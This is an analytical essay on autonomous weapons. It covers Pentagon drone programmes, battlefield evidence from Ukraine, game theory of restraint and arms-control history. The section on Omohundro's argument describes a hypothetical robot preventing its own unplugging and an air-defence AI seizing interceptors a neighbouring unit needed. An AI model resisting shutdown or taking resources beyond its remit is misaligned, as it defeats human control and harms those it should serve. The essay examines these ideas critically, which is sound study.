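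Suppliers influence what the Pentagon thinks it needs. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that a second effort, Project Meridian, will identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions by 28 January 2027. Its three leaders include Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril. The Pentagon can also drop a supplier that asks for limits, as it did Anthropic in their dispute.

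The command may be less committed to autonomy than its name suggests. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and a drone with no crew can still have a pilot on the ground. Hegseth also has a reason to want cheap drones that is unrelated to machines choosing targets. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports a growing view within the Pentagon that it can't keep relying on some of the world's most expensive weapons.

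### Omohundro's warning about careless design

If these pressures produce autonomous systems, the next question is how the systems will behave. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a preprint of an article that appeared in a journal in 2014, argued that they are likely to act in antisocial and harmful ways unless designers take great care. The argument runs roughly as follows:

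1. Military and economic competition rewards systems that act without waiting for people.
2. Designers want such a system to make the best use of its information and equipment, so they build it to be approximately rational. It picks the action with the highest expected score on its goal.
3. Whatever the goal, a system can usually score higher if it keeps running, acquires more resources, makes copies of itself and wastes less.
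4. It will therefore tend to do these things even though nobody asked for them.

His example is a chess-playing robot that scores possible futures by the games it wins. Any future in which someone has unplugged it gets a low score, so if the robot can foresee being unplugged and can prevent it, it will, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

The first step describes military procurement well. The third applies only to a system that can predict the consequences of its own shutdown and has some way to avoid it, which excludes nearly everything now flying in Ukraine. A guidance module that follows a patch of pixels can kill the wrong person, but it won't try to acquire resources. The argument applies better to an AI agent that runs an air-defence network for days and may reassign radars, interceptors and computing power. If developers scored it only on the drones it shot down, it might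 take interceptors from a neighbouring unit that needed them more. Even there, the argument covers only what an ideal reasoner would tend to do, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real agent would act this way.

Omohundro proposes starting with limited systems that engineers can mathematically prove safe, then using those to help build stronger ones. Engineers can prove useful things about ordinary code, such as that a drone's motor will cut out after ten minutes, but they can't yet prove that a recognition system will never mistake a farm truck for a launcher, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a farm truck. Proofs also take time, and militaries that stop to write them lose ground in the same competition that makes autonomy attractive.

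### What onboard guidance has achieved in Ukraine

The best-known figure on the benefit of autonomy, from the CSIS report, is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each attempt is independent, an army needs on average five to ten drones per success at the lower rate and fewer than 1.5 at the higher. This fits the report's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

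CSIS based the report on dozens of interviews with military officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell this technology. This is weaker evidence than a trial in which the same pilots attack the same targets with and without the software. According to the summary, strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, but the two ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The Ukrainian forces also count a strike as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius", not necessarily on a specific point, so the higher rate doesn't establish that the drones are precise enough to use on a street with civilians.

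According to Dir.bg's *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна*, which relays a New York Times investigation, the Bumblebee drone linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt scores direct hits more than 70% of the time. This is consistent with the first figure, but it isn't clear how independent the two are.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, and the defence ministry have since put seven companies' drones through the same test, which RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* describes. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Companies needed two hits in at most three attempts to pass. Six did, and earned a recommendation for purchase.

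A pass is weak evidence about any one product, because a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of getting at least two hits in three. The companies' results as a group are harder to attribute to luck, since seven such drones would produce six or more passes only about 6% of the time. RBC-Ukraine does not mention any jamming or decoys in the trial, and those conditions matter most. Brave1 says that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold in 2026, but soldiers may simply have flown more of these drones.

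In both the Brave1 test and the Bumblebee's attacks, a person picks the target and the software finishes the attack. Such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. The strongest evidence that onboard AI is militarily valuable therefore comes from weapons that don't choose their own targets.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Two reports from 2026 describe drones that went further. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that the first report appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. The attack it describes took place about two years earlier. Its source is Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press conference at Ukraine's embassy in Britain.

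Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km to the front near Bakhmut and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link and sent back no video. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, people later flew other drones over the area and saw what he called "a couple of soldiers, a truck". Nobody had recorded the attacks, and he had not overseen the test.

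The test is plausible but poorly confirmed, because the claim rests on one man's second-hand account and an inference from the bodies. *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian news report, adds that the scene looked much like other places where ordinary Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers. This makes a drone attack more likely, but it can't show that the drone had no pilot. The accounts also differ slightly on his company's role. HuffPost Greece says he supplied the technology, while *Potrjeno* says the drones weren't Aero Center's.

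Even if everything he said is true, his account weakens the idea that jamming leaves armies no choice. Kokhanovskyy said the Ukrainians never adopted the method more widely, and officials said Ukraine bars AI from the final decision to attack. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) points to the danger of hitting friendly troops or civilians and the lack of comparison with human pilots. An army under heavy jamming apparently tried full autonomy, then went without it for two more years. The pressure hasn't gone away, however. Kokhanovskyy also said the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to loosen its rules.

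### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the Russian case is better. The New York Times reported on 24 August 2026 that a Russian Molniya drone had killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators found. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that flew that day gave off no radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers with unencrypted data, including terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drones were trained to attack.

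The missing antenna means that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone can follow a preset route to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The code suggests that this one did choose its target. Investigators think operators sent it to the petrol station and left the software to find something to hit there, such as a propane tank.

Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Nvidia confirmed that the computers reporters photographed were its Jetson Orin modules, but those were in two other drones, and the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Everyone who examined the code works for a country at war with Russia. The finding is credible on balance, though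 no neutral expert appears to have checked it.

*Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software did not mistake the three victims for soldiers. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building.

Autonomy also gave the defenders a new way to counter drones. In Zaporizhzhia they have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone that flies without a link to an operator can't be jammed, but nobody can correct it when a disguise causes it to misidentify a target.

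Ukraine is also moving toward autonomy. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks.

### Rivalry as a game

People who claim that rivalry makes autonomy inevitable usually assume that each side gains by delegating lethal decisions to machines, no matter what the other side does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how much their conclusion depends on this assumption. In a simple game, two equal states each choose to delegate or hold back, and each state scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

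In the pessimistic version, delegating alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, mutual delegation 2 and restraint alone 1. Each state does better by delegating whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival delegates. Both therefore delegate and get 2, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint fails even if each state fully trusts the other to hold back.

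Swapping the two best results makes mutual restraint worth 4 and delegating alone worth 3. A state might rank them this way if it feared accidents and escalation more than it valued a temporary lead.

| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 2 |

The best choice now depends on *p*, the chance that the rival holds back:

holding back: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

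delegating: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

If *p* is a government's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, holding back is at least as good as delegating when 1 + 3*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is at least 50%. Two governments with these preferences could still both delegate because each thought the other probably would. A minister who announces that autonomy is inevitable lowers *p* on both sides and so makes both governments more likely to delegate.

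Verification works differently in each version. In the second, it helps by changing a state's estimate of *p*, the chance that its rival will hold back. At *p* = 40%, holding back is worth 2.2 and delegating 2.4. If inspections raise *p* to 80%, holding back is worth 3.4 and delegating 2.8. Early warning also helps, because a state that learns quickly of cheating can respond before it loses much. If this raises the value of holding back alone from 1 to 1.5, holding back becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 33%.

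In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that knows its rival is holding back still does better by cheating, so verification has to come with a threat. Suppose the rival responds to detected cheating by delegating as well, so that cheating brings 2 instead of 4. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* on average, which falls below the 3 from restraint once *d* exceeds 50%.

*d* may be low because autonomy is so hard to verify. The threat also creates a problem, because a state that keeps autonomous software ready in case its rival cheats looks much like one that is about to cheat.

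Which version is closer to the truth probably depends on the task. Few leaders would want a machine to launch nuclear weapons even if no rival had such a machine, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should keep control of that decision. Using machines to search for launchers behind enemy lines under heavy jamming looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. The assumed symmetry between rivals is also unrealistic for a country at war with a larger neighbour. Ukraine saves soldiers by delegating tasks to machines, regardless of what Russia does, and a promise of Russian restraint would not make up for its shortage of soldiers.

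### Which tasks need a machine to choose?

The case for autonomy is strongest in defence against incoming missiles, because a crew with two seconds per missile can't usefully approve each shot. Most proposals to limit autonomous weapons already allow this use.

Terminal guidance needs autonomy only for the last part of a flight, after a person has chosen the target. A strike on a fixed bridge or depot needs good navigation, but a planner can pick the target days ahead. In intelligence work, software can search thousands of images without the authority to launch a weapon. The strongest remaining case for letting software select targets is the search for mobile targets out of range of any communications link, such as a rocket launcher that moves every half hour. An army that insists on human selection will miss some of these targets, and some of the missed launchers will fire.

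Armies have options other than autonomy for coping with jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit modernised satellite navigation, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). But a cable can snag or run out, and an enemy may find a way to jam the new receivers.

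A shortage of soldiers doesn't require machines to choose targets either. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns against assuming the robots were autonomous, because people steered the robots remotely in a similar operation in 2024. Automated guidance has also made it easier to find people who can operate drones. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with this guidance in half an hour to a day.

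Supporters of autonomy can argue that it only has to be useful, since nobody wins a war by using only the weapons they strictly need. That is reasonable, but militaries then have to weigh its usefulness against the risk to civilians and their own troops. Necessity would settle the question, but the evidence supports it for very few tasks.

### When speed hurts the side that has it

Fast systems also make mistakes quickly. The Patriot batteries involved in the 2003 accidents were defending against missiles, the task for which the case for automation is strongest. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that a fault during a 200 km autonomous flight could turn a drone against friendly forces or civilians.

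An enemy can also exploit speed. If a battery has 16 interceptors and fires automatically at everything that looks like a missile, 16 cheap decoys will empty it. A crew with a minute to think might hold some interceptors back.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he correctly reported the warning as a false alarm. A faster system would have left less time for his judgment.

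Escalation becomes a danger when both sides automate, as in the border clash that Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine. The damage depends on how many times the two systems can respond before people step in. If each system takes 5 seconds to respond with one more weapon than the other has just used, and commanders need two minutes to understand what is happening and shut it down, the systems respond 24 times in total and fire 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 weapons. If the software has to stop after three responses in total and wait for a person, the systems fire six weapons.

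No war is known to have started like this, but something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down by hundreds of points within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Armies could build similar pauses into their software. A gun that shoots down missiles has no time to pause, but intercepting a missile kills nobody on the other side. The decision to fire back at the launcher, which would kill people, can usually wait for a person. But rival armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can impose a pause on all its traders.

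### Past attempts at restraint

Useful weapons haven't always spread unchecked. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas but didn't use them against each other on the battlefield. The 1925 protocol against gas had no inspectors, and fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the treaty, since Japan used gas against China, which couldn't respond in kind.

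An attempt to restrain submarine warfare failed. In a 1936 protocol, the major naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety. But submarines had no room for these people and were easy to sink when they surfaced. Germany soon abandoned the rule, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

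Inspections have made a difference in other arms agreements. The Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each inspect the other's sites, and the treaty lasted until 2019. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining.

A complete ban on autonomy in weapons would resemble the submarine rule, because it would require armies to give up something that works, and it would be as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons. The components are also on general sale, with versions of the Jetson Orin starting at $249. Chatham House argues that a military ban on an autonomous technology may not be practical if companies sell something as good or better.

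A narrower rule against machines that select people as targets has better prospects. Militaries would give up less, since they could still defend ships automatically and let drones finish attacks that a person had chosen. But the rule would still have no inspectors, and fear of retaliation restrains a government only if the victim can tell that a machine chose the target. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the code only because the Russians had not encrypted it.
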